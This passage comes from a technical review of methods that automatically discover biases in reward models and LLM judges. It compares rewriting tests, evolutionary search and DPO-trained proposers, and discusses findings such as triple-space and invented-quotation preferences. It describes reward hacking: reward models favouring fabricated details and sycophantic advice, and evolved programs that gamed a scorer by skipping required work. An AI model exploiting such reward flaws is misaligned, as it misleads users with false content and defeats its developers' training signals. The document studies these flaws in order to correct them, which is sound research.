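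One rejected candidate was the prestige of the applicant's university. The rewriter had replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which changed the level of the degree as well as the institution. Another was wordiness, which the rewriter increased by expanding each bullet point into two long sentences. Only 48% of those pairs were acceptable. That edit is very similar to the long bullets in Wang and colleagues' search, so a filter like this might have removed long bullets before the final test.

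One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and these ratings were within one point of GPT-5.2's on 80% of the pairs. That is a lenient standard, because a 3 and a 4 are one point apart but fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. The filter also limits what the search can cover. It rejected all three versions of the résumé-length test, so the results don't show whether the models favour long résumés.

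In BiasScope, the model that adds a feature to a wrong answer may accidentally correct it, and a judge that then chooses that answer has not made a mistake. To check for this, Lai and colleagues had another model compare the final answers in each pair. The two responses gave the same answer in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the edited ones. That is an increase of 1.9 percentage points, while the judges' error rates rose by 4.5 to 10.8 points, so accidental corrections can't explain the whole effect.

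Their length check is less reassuring. On RewardBench, the edits raised the error rates of two judges by an average of 20.8 points and made the responses about 30% longer. When the researchers cut the edited responses back to roughly their original length, the increase fell to 2.2 points. About nine-tenths of the effect disappeared, although Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause. Cutting a response may also remove the added feature or leave a sentence unfinished, which would make the response less attractive for reasons other than length. Responses that had only been padded and then cut produced 2.5 points fewer errors than the originals, which suggests that cutting itself makes responses less attractive. The other features probably contribute something beyond length, but the experiment can't show how much.

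### Removing the feature and rewriting twice

A test can remove a feature as well as add it. RewardExplainer (He et al.) does both, starting with two responses to the same prompt, one of which has a higher reward. A language model confirms that the candidate feature is clear in the higher-scoring response and weak or absent in the other, and marks the relevant passages. The rewriter then adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, keeping its edits close to those passages. The candidate passes only if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

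If a rewriter improved all the text it edited, the reward would rise both when it added the feature and when it removed it, so its candidates would fail. With FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, one of the three target models, 45.6% of the candidates proposed by GPT-4o passed the adding test and 35.6% passed both tests. More than a fifth of the candidates that passed the adding test therefore failed the removal test.

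Passing both tests on one pair of responses is still only modest evidence that a feature affects the score. The program checks only the direction of each change, and almost any edit is likely to raise an unusually low score or lower an unusually high one, which is the pattern that passes the tests. Failing one test does not prove that the feature has no effect, either. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to responses that lack it and removing it from responses that have it measure different quantities, which need not be equal. For example, deleting the headings from a long guide may lower its score by more than adding headings to a short answer would raise that answer's score.

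UNMASK has the most reliable check that a feature has been removed, because each feature is a line of code. After GPT-4o edits a text, Ravuru and Srivastava run the code again and reject the edit if the code still returns true. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label still applies. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback and a record of earlier attempts. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

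Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on features they expected to have no effect when removed. In film reviews, words such as "awful" predict the rating because they express the reviewer's opinion. The researchers removed 13 such features while preserving each review's overall sentiment, and none of the removals significantly changed the classifier's predictions. If editing alone affected the classifier, some of these removals should have changed its predictions. However, the code can't guarantee that nothing else changed. When a text contains several suspect features, the rewriter normally removes them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper limit on each feature's effect.

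Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, corrects for the rewriter's unintended changes by rewriting each text twice. To test it, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured whether a reward model scored reviews higher for an opening vowel, which should be irrelevant. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, without being instructed to, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these versions suggests that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions, neither of which has typos, gives the correct effect of zero. The method works if the rewriter's unintended changes are the same in both directions and if they affect the reward equally whether or not the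 feature is present. It wouldn't solve the problem with the quotations, because the rewriter adds an answer along with the quotation and would probably delete both.

### Deciding whether a rewarded feature is unwanted

Even a perfect edit shows only that the reward model favours a feature. To determine whether the feature is unwanted, Wang and colleagues' search uses a reference judge to compare the same two responses. For triple spaces, the judge win rate was 0.02 with all three rewriters, and few people would disagree that triple spaces are unwanted.

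The suggestion to see a mental health professional is harder to assess. It came from prompts asking the assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory. In one prompt, the user believed that aircraft trails were chemicals meant for population control. The original response was "I can't help with that," and the rewriter added "If this is causing you distress, consider speaking with a mental health professional." Additions like this raised the reward by 2.46 to 3.20, more than twice as much as triple spaces did. The judge win rate was between 0.17 and 0.26, so the feature easily met the definition of a bias.

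The judge's preference is defensible, because the user had not mentioned any distress and the suggestion could come across as a diagnosis. The suggestion also doesn't address aircraft trails. In another pair, the user wanted confirmation that the rapper Tupac Shakur was alive in Cuba, and the same advice seems out of place. But such beliefs frighten some of the people who hold them, and a conditional suggestion may be kinder to those people than a bare refusal. The average win rate combines frightened users with those who aren't. Separately testing prompts that express distress would show whether the judge's preference changes when the advice is more relevant.

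The choice of responses also limits what we can conclude from the verdict. Someone asking about aircraft trails probably wants to know what they are, and neither version explains this. The reward model may favour anything that softens a curt refusal. If so, a reader could accept every measurement and still object to calling the bias a preference for mental health advice.

Comparing responses one pair at a time can also miss problems caused by repetition. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter. The judge win rate was 0.50 each time, so this did not count as a bias. The phrase is harmless in one answer, but a policy trained on that reward might learn to end every answer with it, which many users would find irritating.

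Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because they consider it broadly aligned with human values. At the end of the search, they read the surviving candidates and remove any that they think people would not mind. This can correct the judge when it treats a harmless feature as bad, but it can't recover a bad feature that the judge treated as good, because the search has already discarded it.

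The search will not report a bias that the judge shares with the reward model, such as a preference for a confident tone. This gap is serious if the two models tend to prefer the same responses. They may, because both learned from human preferences, and Skywork's developers also used language models to help select their training comparisons.

The judge's verdicts may also depend on which model made the edits. The judge win rate was highest with Claude Haiku's edits for 11 of the 17 candidates, and for four of them it rose above 0.5 only with those edits. One of the four was the description of mistakes that get people caught, with win rates of 0.23 for GPT-5 mini, 0.57 for Claude Haiku and 0.21 for Grok. Claude Haiku may have made better or more restrained edits, or Claude Sonnet, the judge, may favor text from a model made by the same company. A second judge from another company would help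 separate these explanations, but calls to the judge were already the largest expense.

The other searches define an unwanted feature differently, but they still require judgement. He et al. used GPT-5.5 to help pick out features unrelated to quality, yet their final list includes precise statements of uncertainty, which are good when the numbers are justified. BiasScope avoids disputes over taste by using questions with objectively correct answers, but an answer key can't settle whether a reply to a frightened conspiracy theorist should mention therapy.

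## Improving candidates with feedback from the reward model

Testing a candidate shows how strongly the target model rewards it, and a search can use that result to improve later candidates as well as to discard failures. Wang and colleagues pass the scores to a language model that writes new versions of the most promising candidates. He and colleagues use the results to train the proposer, so that its first suggestions are more often right. Both methods may find features that a proposer would not suggest after reading the responses once, but they can also steer the search towards whatever the model writing the candidates happens to do well.

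### One round of evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, and produces variations of them for the next round. Wang and colleagues start with the 64 candidates from their proposer. They test these on 16 prompts and keep 16 candidates. Four more rounds follow, each with the same steps:

1. A language model writes four variations of each of the 16 survivors. It receives the candidate's history and the rest of the population. The 64 variations join their 16 parents.
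2. A language model groups candidates that mean the same thing, and the program keeps one from each group.
3. The program draws 32 prompts. GPT-5 mini adds each feature to responses to those prompts, and the reward model scores the responses with and without it.
4. The program drops the candidates with the lowest reward differences. It can drop up to 40% of the population, but never a candidate whose reward difference is above zero.
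5. The reference judge compares the pairs for the remaining candidates. The program drops up to 30% of candidates, starting with the highest judge win rates, but never one with a win rate below 0.5.
6. The program selects the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, or 10 in the last round.

Calling the judge only after the reward filter saves money. A check on held-out data with all three rewriters then typically reduces the final 10 candidates to between zero and five per topic.

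The search has two goals, a high reward difference and a low judge win rate, and there is no obvious way to trade one against the other. A Pareto frontier avoids having to choose an exchange rate. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Here are five candidates with invented scores:

| Candidate | Reward difference | Judge win rate | Candidates that beat it on both |
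|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes an unnamed expert | 2.0 | 0.45 | None |
| Ends with a proverb | 1.2 | 0.20 | None |
| Doubles a word | 0.4 | 0.03 | None |
| Repeats the question | 1.0 | 0.30 | The proverb |
| Adds an exclamation mark | 0.3 | 0.35 | The proverb, the doubled word and the repeated question |

The expert, the proverb and the doubled word form the frontier. The program takes them first, then takes the frontier of the remaining candidates, which is the repeated question, and continues until it has enough. If a frontier has more candidates than there are places left, the program keeps those with the largest reward differences. With only two places, it would drop the doubled word, even though the judge rates it lowest.

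### From a typo to triple spaces

The search that found triple spaces began with an accident. One of the sampled responses to questions about politics contained a typo, and the proposer listed spelling mistakes as a candidate. Wang and colleagues traced what happened next:

| Step | Feature | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
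| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model gave responses with the first two features lower scores on average, so these features were not biases. The search kept them because the reward filter is lenient and the judge rarely preferred them. A candidate with a judge win rate of zero is on the frontier unless another candidate also has zero and a higher reward difference. If the search had kept only candidates with positive reward differences, it would have dropped the spelling mistakes in the first round and lost the route that led from them to triple spaces.

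These scores are imprecise because they come from small batches. The confidence interval from the later test implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 across responses in the reward difference for triple spaces. If each prompt supplied one response, a batch of 32 would measure the average to within about ±0.9. The fall from 0.91 to 0.41 could therefore easily be due to chance, and in the final test on politics questions, the measured effect of triple spaces was 1.00 or more with every rewriter.

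Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 of their topics, with 240 pairs for each. Nine of the results show the range:

| Topic | Reward difference |
|---|---|
| Confirming a conspiracy theory | 2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The model's consciousness and identity | 2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Political events and figures | 1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Common health problems | 1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | 0.25 ± 0.31 |
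| School mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Short explanations of scientific concepts | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

Across the 20 topics, the effect was clearly positive for 11, clearly negative for seven and too close to zero to classify for two. The average effect was only 0.07. If the search had pooled the topics, spacing would probably have appeared to make no difference, although the reward model responds strongly to it on most of them. This is good evidence for searching one topic at a time. It also means that "the reward model favours triple spaces" is true only for certain kinds of prompt.

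Wang and colleagues observe that the bias tends to appear when a conversational prompt calls for plain text. The reason for this pattern is unknown. The observation would explain the penalties for Python and web pages, where spacing can matter, but not those for emails and explanations of scientific concepts, which are also plain text and have the two largest penalties.

### Does repeated variation help?

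The triple-space case shows that variation can be useful. To find out whether it usually is, Wang and colleagues compared three settings that each test 320 candidates per topic. The depth-5 setting is the one described above, with 64 initial candidates and four rounds of 64 variations. Depth 3 has the same initial candidates and two rounds of 128 variations. Depth 1 tests all 320 candidates at once. A language model writes four variations of each of the 64 initial candidates before any of them has a score, so it can't concentrate the variations on the candidates that did well.

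Counting confirmed features would give too much credit to a search that found the same bias five times. The researchers therefore devised a diversity-adjusted score. They discard features with a judge win rate above a chosen threshold, sort the rest by reward difference, and compute

$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\big)$$

Here e_i is the embedding of feature i's description, and ⟨e_i, e_j⟩ is its similarity to the description of a feature higher on the list, where 1 means the same direction. The first feature counts in full. Suppose a search confirms three features, again with invented numbers:

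| Feature | Reward difference | Judge win rate | Highest similarity to a feature above it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes an unnamed expert | 2.0 | 0.45 | None above | 2.0 |
| Cites an unnamed study | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Doubles a word | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7 |

The score is 3.0, compared with 4.5 for a simple sum. The unnamed study adds little because it closely resembles the unnamed expert. If the judge threshold were 0.4, the expert would drop out and the study would count in full. Wang and colleagues report the score for every threshold from 0 to 0.5.

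The score adds up reward differences, so one feature with an inflated effect can outweigh several genuine biases. It also measures similarity with embeddings, which had proved less accurate than a language model for grouping candidates.

Depth 5 did best, then depth 3, then depth 1. Only six of the 20 topics produced any confirmed features, and the researchers ran each setting once. Each topic is a separate search, so a single run still provides six comparisons. The trends across them were roughly consistent, which makes the ranking less likely to be pure luck but leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. The abstract presents the result as evidence that evolution outperforms a flat search, but the body of the paper says that rigorous conclusions would need more runs.

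Results seem to vary a good deal from run to run. The main search, which used the depth-5 settings, found triple spaces in the politics topic, but politics is not among the six. The same settings apparently led to a confirmed bias for politics once and to none in the comparison. The discovery began with a typo in one sampled response, so another run could easily miss it.

Depth 5 may also have done better, even if its ideas were no better, because it retests the surviving candidates in every round and so has several chances to eliminate those that did well by luck. Depth 1 chooses its 10 finalists from 320 candidates after a single test, so more of them are likely to be flukes that fail on held-out data. A fairer comparison would have depth 1 retest its best candidates before choosing finalists. If depth 5 still did better, its advantage would be due to the variations.

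A single run can also be misleading in evolutionary search for computer programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search strategies 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about transferring data cheaply between cloud servers, the strategy with the lowest expected score from one run had the highest when the researchers took the best of 40 runs. The best balance between more runs and longer runs depended on the task, the strategy and the budget. For one strategy on a scheduling task, stopping after 40 of the 200 iterations and using the rest of the budget for new runs worked best.

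*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, compared evolutionary search with independent attempts by the number of tokens each used. An evolutionary search has to show the language model earlier programs, so each proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt. When both methods were given the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The other three wins, of 23 to 28%, all came from one geometry problem on which edits to a good program kept improving it.

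This objection about compute is weaker for reward models, because rewriting and judging take far more compute than proposing. Under the published settings, depth 5 requires up to 11,264 tests per topic, each of one candidate on one prompt, and the other two settings require up to 10,240. Having 10% more tests is unlikely to explain the ranking.

The second paper's scheduling task produced a result that is more worrying for bias searches. Some programs earned high scores by leaving out most of the transactions they were supposed to schedule, and in one run the 69 best programs all exploited this flaw in the scoring. An evolutionary search for biases could amplify its rewriter's habits in the same way, because if a feature benefits from those habits, variations of it probably will too.

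On other tasks, evolution clearly helps. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared methods for writing programs that manage mobile networks, with 64 proposals and ten runs for each. The evolutionary methods kept improving, while prompting the model for more programs gained little after the first few. The comparison equalised the number of proposals but not the number of tokens. Still, the value of iteration probably depends on whether good candidates lie several small steps away from obvious ones. The triple-space bias did, but one case doesn't show how common this is among reward model biases.

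### BiasScope's growing library

BiasScope also works in rounds, but it uses confirmed biases to try to mislead the judge rather than writing variations of them. It adds each new bias to the library that the teacher model uses to rewrite the worse responses. In the next round, the judge therefore evaluates responses that appeal to a wider range of biases, and its mistakes may reveal others.

Lai and colleagues found most of the biases in the early rounds. For Qwen3-8B, they confirmed nine in the first round, four in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. One of the first nine was length bias, which was already in the starting library. The totals for other judges also levelled off by the fourth round, which was the preset limit.

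Lai and colleagues interpret this as the search gradually exhausting the biases it can discover. The result depends on the search as much as on the judge, because every round uses the same comparisons and the same teacher, and each new candidate has to differ from everything in a growing library. Larger data sets produced more biases in a single round, so a total that has levelled off on one data set is not an estimate of how many biases the judge has.

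BiasScope normally checks candidates at the end of every round, and only biases that raise the judge's error rate enter the library. An alternative version leaves all checking until the last round. Checking every round found 29 biases in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 27 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 27 and 21 when checking only at the end. The average error rates that the biases caused were almost the same under both methods, so the extra biases were about as strong as the rest.

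A plausible explanation is that when the library contains only biases that affect the judge, more of the rewritten responses should produce informative mistakes. But repeated checking also gives weak candidates extra chances to pass. A bias that fails in one round does not enter the library, so the teacher can propose it again in slightly different words, and it may then pass.

A candidate could pass by luck, because any increase in the error rate is enough. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" passed in the first round with an error rate of 37.1%, when the rate on the original responses was 36.7%. In the third and fourth rounds, the rate on the original responses was 37.1%, so the candidate would have failed even with the same error rate. Because the differences were only two and six biases, the experiment gives modest support for checking every round.

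### Training the proposer on test results

An evolutionary search has to start over for each topic. RewardExplainer is meant to retain lessons from past tests by updating the proposer's weights. He et al. train the proposer in two stages, using small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads 4,825 pairs of responses that the target model has scored and suggests features that might explain why one response scored higher. The small model is trained to imitate these suggestions. This teaches it to write candidates in the right form, but the suggestions are untested guesses.

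The second stage uses feedback from the target model. For each of 4,000 response pairs, the small model writes four sets of candidates at a high temperature, and the program removes duplicates. GPT-5.4-mini then adds and removes each candidate feature for the two-directional test. Candidates that pass in both directions form the chosen set, M⁺. An equal number of other candidates for the same pair form the rejected set, M⁻.

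The small model trains on these sets with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely without a separate reward model. With x for the prompt and its two responses, π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for a fixed reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

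This loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model, with changes in log-probability in place of rewards. If the two models are identical at the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen set by 2 and lowers that of the rejected set by 3, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 with He and colleagues' β of 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.47.

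After training, the model can suggest features for a new pair in one step, without any rewriting. For the smaller models, both stages together took about three and a half hours on one GPU, not counting the time spent testing candidates. But the training is specific to one reward model, so a new reward model needs new tests and a new proposer.

He and colleagues evaluated the proposers on 300 new response pairs, with three candidates for each. The table shows the percentage of candidates that passed in both directions, before and after the DPO stage:

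| Target model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 → 48.4 | 31.8 → 44.4 | 33.0 → 45.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0 | 27.1 → 41.4 | 25.5 → 39.0 | 27.7 → 38.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 38.0 → 42.9 | 35.9 → 45.3 | 39.9 → 45.3 |

Every proposer improved and then outperformed GPT-4o, a much more capable general model. He and colleagues trained the combination with the smallest gain, Qwen3-4B with RM-Mistral-7B, three times with different random seeds. The success rate averaged 43.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and each of the three proposers outperformed GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs.

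### What counts as success

The success rates use a lenient threshold that counts a change of any size in the expected direction. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a feature passed with a gain of 5.7 in one direction and a loss of 0.7 in the other. Training treats this feature as being as good as another that passed with a gain of 0.3, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to only a 57% chance that the edited response is preferred to the original.

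If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, and the two results were independent, 25% of candidates would pass by chance. 48.4% is substantially above chance, but 32.3% is not far above it, and the imitation-only proposers for the Skywork model were barely above it. Even after training, more than half of the candidates failed, so RewardExplainer's suggestions still need testing before anyone relies on them.

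The 25% chance rate implied by two coin flips is only a rough baseline. The actual chance rate may be higher, because each pair has a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, and edits tend to move such scores closer together. It may also be lower if candidates without a usable edit count as failures. The rewriter can decline a candidate that it can't change locally, and He and colleagues calculate the rates over "all valid mechanisms", so it is unclear how they count such candidates. Rates below 25% are possible, since a comparison method that chose features from a fixed list passed only 19 to 23% of the time.

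He and colleagues could have used a better baseline. They also made random edits to 50 response pairs to evaluate the quality of their rewriting, but they reported only how graders rated these edits, not how often the edits passed both tests. That pass rate would show about how often to expect success from a proposer that knows nothing about the reward model.

### Does training favour features that are easy to edit?

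A candidate can end up in the rejected set because the rewriter made a poor edit, so training can push the proposer toward features that the rewriter handles well. Suppose a reward model favours dry humour that runs through a whole response. If the rewriter can't add it with a small edit, the candidate will fail and may end up in the rejected set. DPO would then make the proposer less likely to suggest humour, even though the suggestion was correct.

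The design contributes to this tendency from the start. The instructions ask for features that a small edit could add or remove. The model that checks for a feature quotes up to five phrases from each response as evidence, none longer than five words, and the rewriter concentrates on those phrases. This suits a closing question or an expression of certainty much better than it suits an argument's structure.

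Training clearly made the proposer better at describing a difference between two responses that matches the reward model's preference. In a separate test that involved no editing, a language model read one candidate and both responses, then chose the response that the candidate would favour. For Qwen3-4B and FsfairX, the choice matched the reward model's preference 73.6% of the time before DPO and 91.6% afterwards.

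But this may also explain part of the rise in the success rate, since a candidate must describe such a difference before it can pass. If both percentages cover the same candidates, and all those that passed pointed to the right response, then the pass rate among candidates that pointed to the right response rose from 44% to 53%. This is a smaller gain than the overall success rate's rise from 32.3% to 48.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from suggesting clearer differences, and some from suggesting ones that affect the reward model's scores. Reporting how many candidates received a usable edit before and after training would help separate the two.

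He and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the rewriter for training and GPT-5-mini for evaluation, so the proposer did not simply learn to exploit one model's habits. But both rewriters come from the same company and may share many habits. Evaluating with a rewriter from another company would be a stronger test, since the long bullets in Wang and colleagues' search lost most of their effect when the rewriter came from another company.

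An edit can also succeed by improving the response. One candidate feature was answering the question directly before giving context. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the lower-scoring response was muddled and mentioned cattle having wings. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more direct but also more clearly correct. Features of this kind will often pass, and the proposer will learn to suggest them.

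Training could also narrow the range of suggestions, which would be a serious drawback when searching for unknown biases. He and colleagues found almost no repetition among the three candidates for a given pair of responses, with fewer than 1% of comparisons above their similarity threshold. But they compared candidates only within each pair, so a proposer that suggested "answers directly", "adds structure" and "gives an example" for every pair would also pass.

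A preference for features that are easy to edit is only partly a fault, because a policy in training may also adopt such features easily, which could make them among the more urgent to find. RewardExplainer's proposer gets feedback only on what raises the reward, so it becomes better at identifying good features as well as biases, and a later step has to separate them. Wang and colleagues' search instead uses the reference judge in every round to move towards unwanted features.

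## What the searches have found and how it has been used

The lists from these searches contain more than 200 features. BiasScope accounts for 197 of them, counting a bias once for each judge that showed it. Many are known biases or special cases of them, and a few seem to be new. He et al. and Lai et al. also used their findings to retrain reward models and judges. Both teams reported improvements, but their experiments provide little evidence about any single feature.

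### Seventeen candidates from Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues' search of Skywork-V2-8B ended with 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on test data. The table shows seven of the 17 candidates. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three rewriters' averages, and the last column gives the share of ordinary responses that already had the feature.

| Feature | Topic | Reward difference | Judge win rate | Already present |
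|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations of terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 | 5.5% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.4% |
| Sentence on what would change the model's view | Political opinions | 1.71 to 3.08 | 0.33 to 0.59 | 2.0% |
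| Advice to document observations or gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 16.5% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour to a platform or the police | Unethical behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Claim to have searched for information | Made-up events | 0.19 to 2.68 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 14.8% |

Several of these are special cases of known biases. One user in the conspiracy topic wanted the assistant to agree that the moon rocks were props. Encouraging that user to gather evidence is a mild form of sycophancy, and so is praising the user's vigilance, which is another of the 17. The bracketed explanations resemble the jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues had already tested. In one pair, the rewriter changed "a computer program" to "a computer program (software algorithm)", which adds a technical term without explaining anything.

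The assistant's claim that it learns continuously is false, since models like the six that wrote the responses don't learn from their conversations. The claim raised the reward less than most of the others did, but the judge disfavored it far more consistently.

The reporting checklist has no obvious counterpart among the standard biases. A user who asked how to sneak into a concert would get instructions for reporting people who do. Triple spaces are the clearest new finding. The sentence about what would change the model's view also seems new, but the judge's verdicts on it were mixed, and many people would consider it a good habit in anyone giving a political opinion.

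The researchers also checked their measurements against a known bias. They tested seven kinds of formatting and found that bold type raised the reward by 0.39 on a broad mixture of prompts and by 1.04 on requests for how-to guides. An earlier study had found a strong preference for bold type in another reward model. The agreement is evidence that the rewriting and scoring steps work, but not that the proposer does, because the researchers chose the seven features themselves.

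### The invented quotation

The most instructive of the 17 is the unsourced quotation from an official, which was found using questions about plausible events that never happened. A good answer to these questions says that the assistant can't confirm the event. Adding the quotation raised the reward by about 1.2, but the judge preferred the answer with the quotation in only 8 to 18% of pairs.

The quotation in the Elden Ring pair also supplied an answer, but not every pair that Wang and colleagues print has this problem. In another pair, a user asked whether PlayStation and PC players could now play Baldur's Gate 3 together, and the original response said it couldn't verify this. The rewriter kept that statement but attributed it to Larian Studios, the game's developer. This edit adds a false source without adding an answer. Scoring the two kinds of pair separately would help show which change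 the reward model favours.

The researchers suspected that the quotation was one instance of a wider preference for invented content, so they wrote their own feature describing specific false details about the event that were not obviously wrong. They wrote it before seeing the test results, so they could not have fitted it to those results. They also told the rewriter not to change whether the response refused or complied, which should have reduced the problem in the Elden Ring pair.

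The broader feature raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, about twice as much as the quotation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people prefer the version with invented details, but the judge preferred that version only 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this help explain why Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

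The search had therefore found a real preference but described it too narrowly. A developer who trusted the description might have trained the reward model to mark down unsourced quotations while it still rewarded invented dates, figures and patch notes. The search tends to produce narrow descriptions because it favours features that a small edit can add. Its later variations can also become more specific, as happened with triple spaces. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the final descriptions and pairs by hand, even when a feature is not a false discovery.

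The broader description may also be wrong. When an event never happened, any specific detail about it is false, so a reward model that gives higher scores to specific answers in general would produce the same result. Adding true details to answers about real events would help test this. If true details raised the reward about as much as false ones, the fault would be that the model fails to distinguish between them, and fixing it would require some form of fact-checking.

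### BiasScope's general labels

Lai and colleagues confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per judge. In the Qwen2.5 family, the number fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 to 14 billion parameters. They take this as a sign that stronger judges are less biased, but the number may also have fallen because stronger judges make fewer mistakes for the teacher to read.

Some of the biases are familiar, such as length, formatting and overconfidence. Others have names that sound new, such as novelty bias, which Lai and colleagues define as overvaluing new or unusual information. The judge with this bias, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also has a familiarity bias, a simplification bias and a complexity bias.

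A judge could have all four biases. For example, it might prefer unusual stories but conventional code. But the list doesn't say when each bias applies, so a reader can't use it to predict which of two new answers the judge will choose. The contradictions may also arise because the teacher's rewriting makes wrong answers longer or more persuasive in general, which would allow opposite labels to pass the test.

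Five of the 14 biases found in the judge Qwen3-8B may also be one known bias under different names. The judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs that each have one objectively correct answer, was about 37% before any editing. Four of the five biases that raised it most were elaboration, explanation, educational value and educational bias, with error rates of 45 to 47%. All four are preferences for fuller explanations, and length bias had a similar error rate of 43.5%.

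In the run that started from social biases, Mistral-7B-Instruct was recorded as having a "speciesism" bias because it had supposedly been unfair to a pufferfish as a candidate for public office. To confirm the bias, the teacher had to add it to wrong answers about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. It is hard to see what most of those edits could have had in common with the original case.

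Labels this general are better seen as hypotheses than as discoveries. A few of BiasScope's definitions are more precise. Exact match bias is a preference for answers that repeat the source text word for word. Actionability bias is a preference for responses that suggest the assistant can do something it can't, such as adding a reminder to a calendar. Both could be tested with small edits. Actionability bias also closely resembles Skywork-V2-8B's preference for the false claim about continuous learning. Two searches with different targets therefore found a preference for false claims about what an assistant can do.

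### Six shortcuts from fifty pairs

He et al. looked for biases in RM-Mistral-7B using 50 response pairs. They kept a candidate feature only if the reward model disagreed with people about the pair and the feature passed the test in both directions. GPT-5.5 then combined and filtered the remaining candidates into six features. Starting from disagreements with people is a sensible safeguard and avoids relying on a reference judge, but it leaves very little data. For example, if the reward model agreed with people on 80% of the pairs, all six features would come from 10 pairs.

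He et al. illustrate the features by editing one answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy," to a question about a model that previously achieved 68%.

| Feature | What the edit does | Named in the proposer's instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same estimate in a second sentence | Yes, as length and redundancy |
| Polished prestige style | Changes the wording to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" | Yes, as prestige language |
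| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" | Yes, as confidence |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by repeating the user's figure of 68% | Partly, as validation |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall | No |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" | No |

The last column matters because He and colleagues' instructions to the proposer include examples of possible shortcuts, and three of the six features closely match those examples. About a fifth of the proposer's training pairs also came from two collections about reward model biases, one of them built by Bharadwaj and colleagues. So although RewardExplainer's proposer doesn't have to choose from a fixed list, it had plenty of help in finding familiar biases. Scope broadening and quantified uncertainty are the strongest candidates for discoveries.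 Quantified uncertainty resembles the invented quotation, since the figure of 80–90% makes the answer look better supported than it is.

He and colleagues used another 100 pairs to compile 15 general preferences of the same reward model, good and bad. These include a preference for plain answers with little unnecessary commentary and a preference for added length that contributes little new information. As with the opposite biases from BiasScope, both may hold for different prompts, and a useful description would have to identify which prompts.

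### Patterns in preference data

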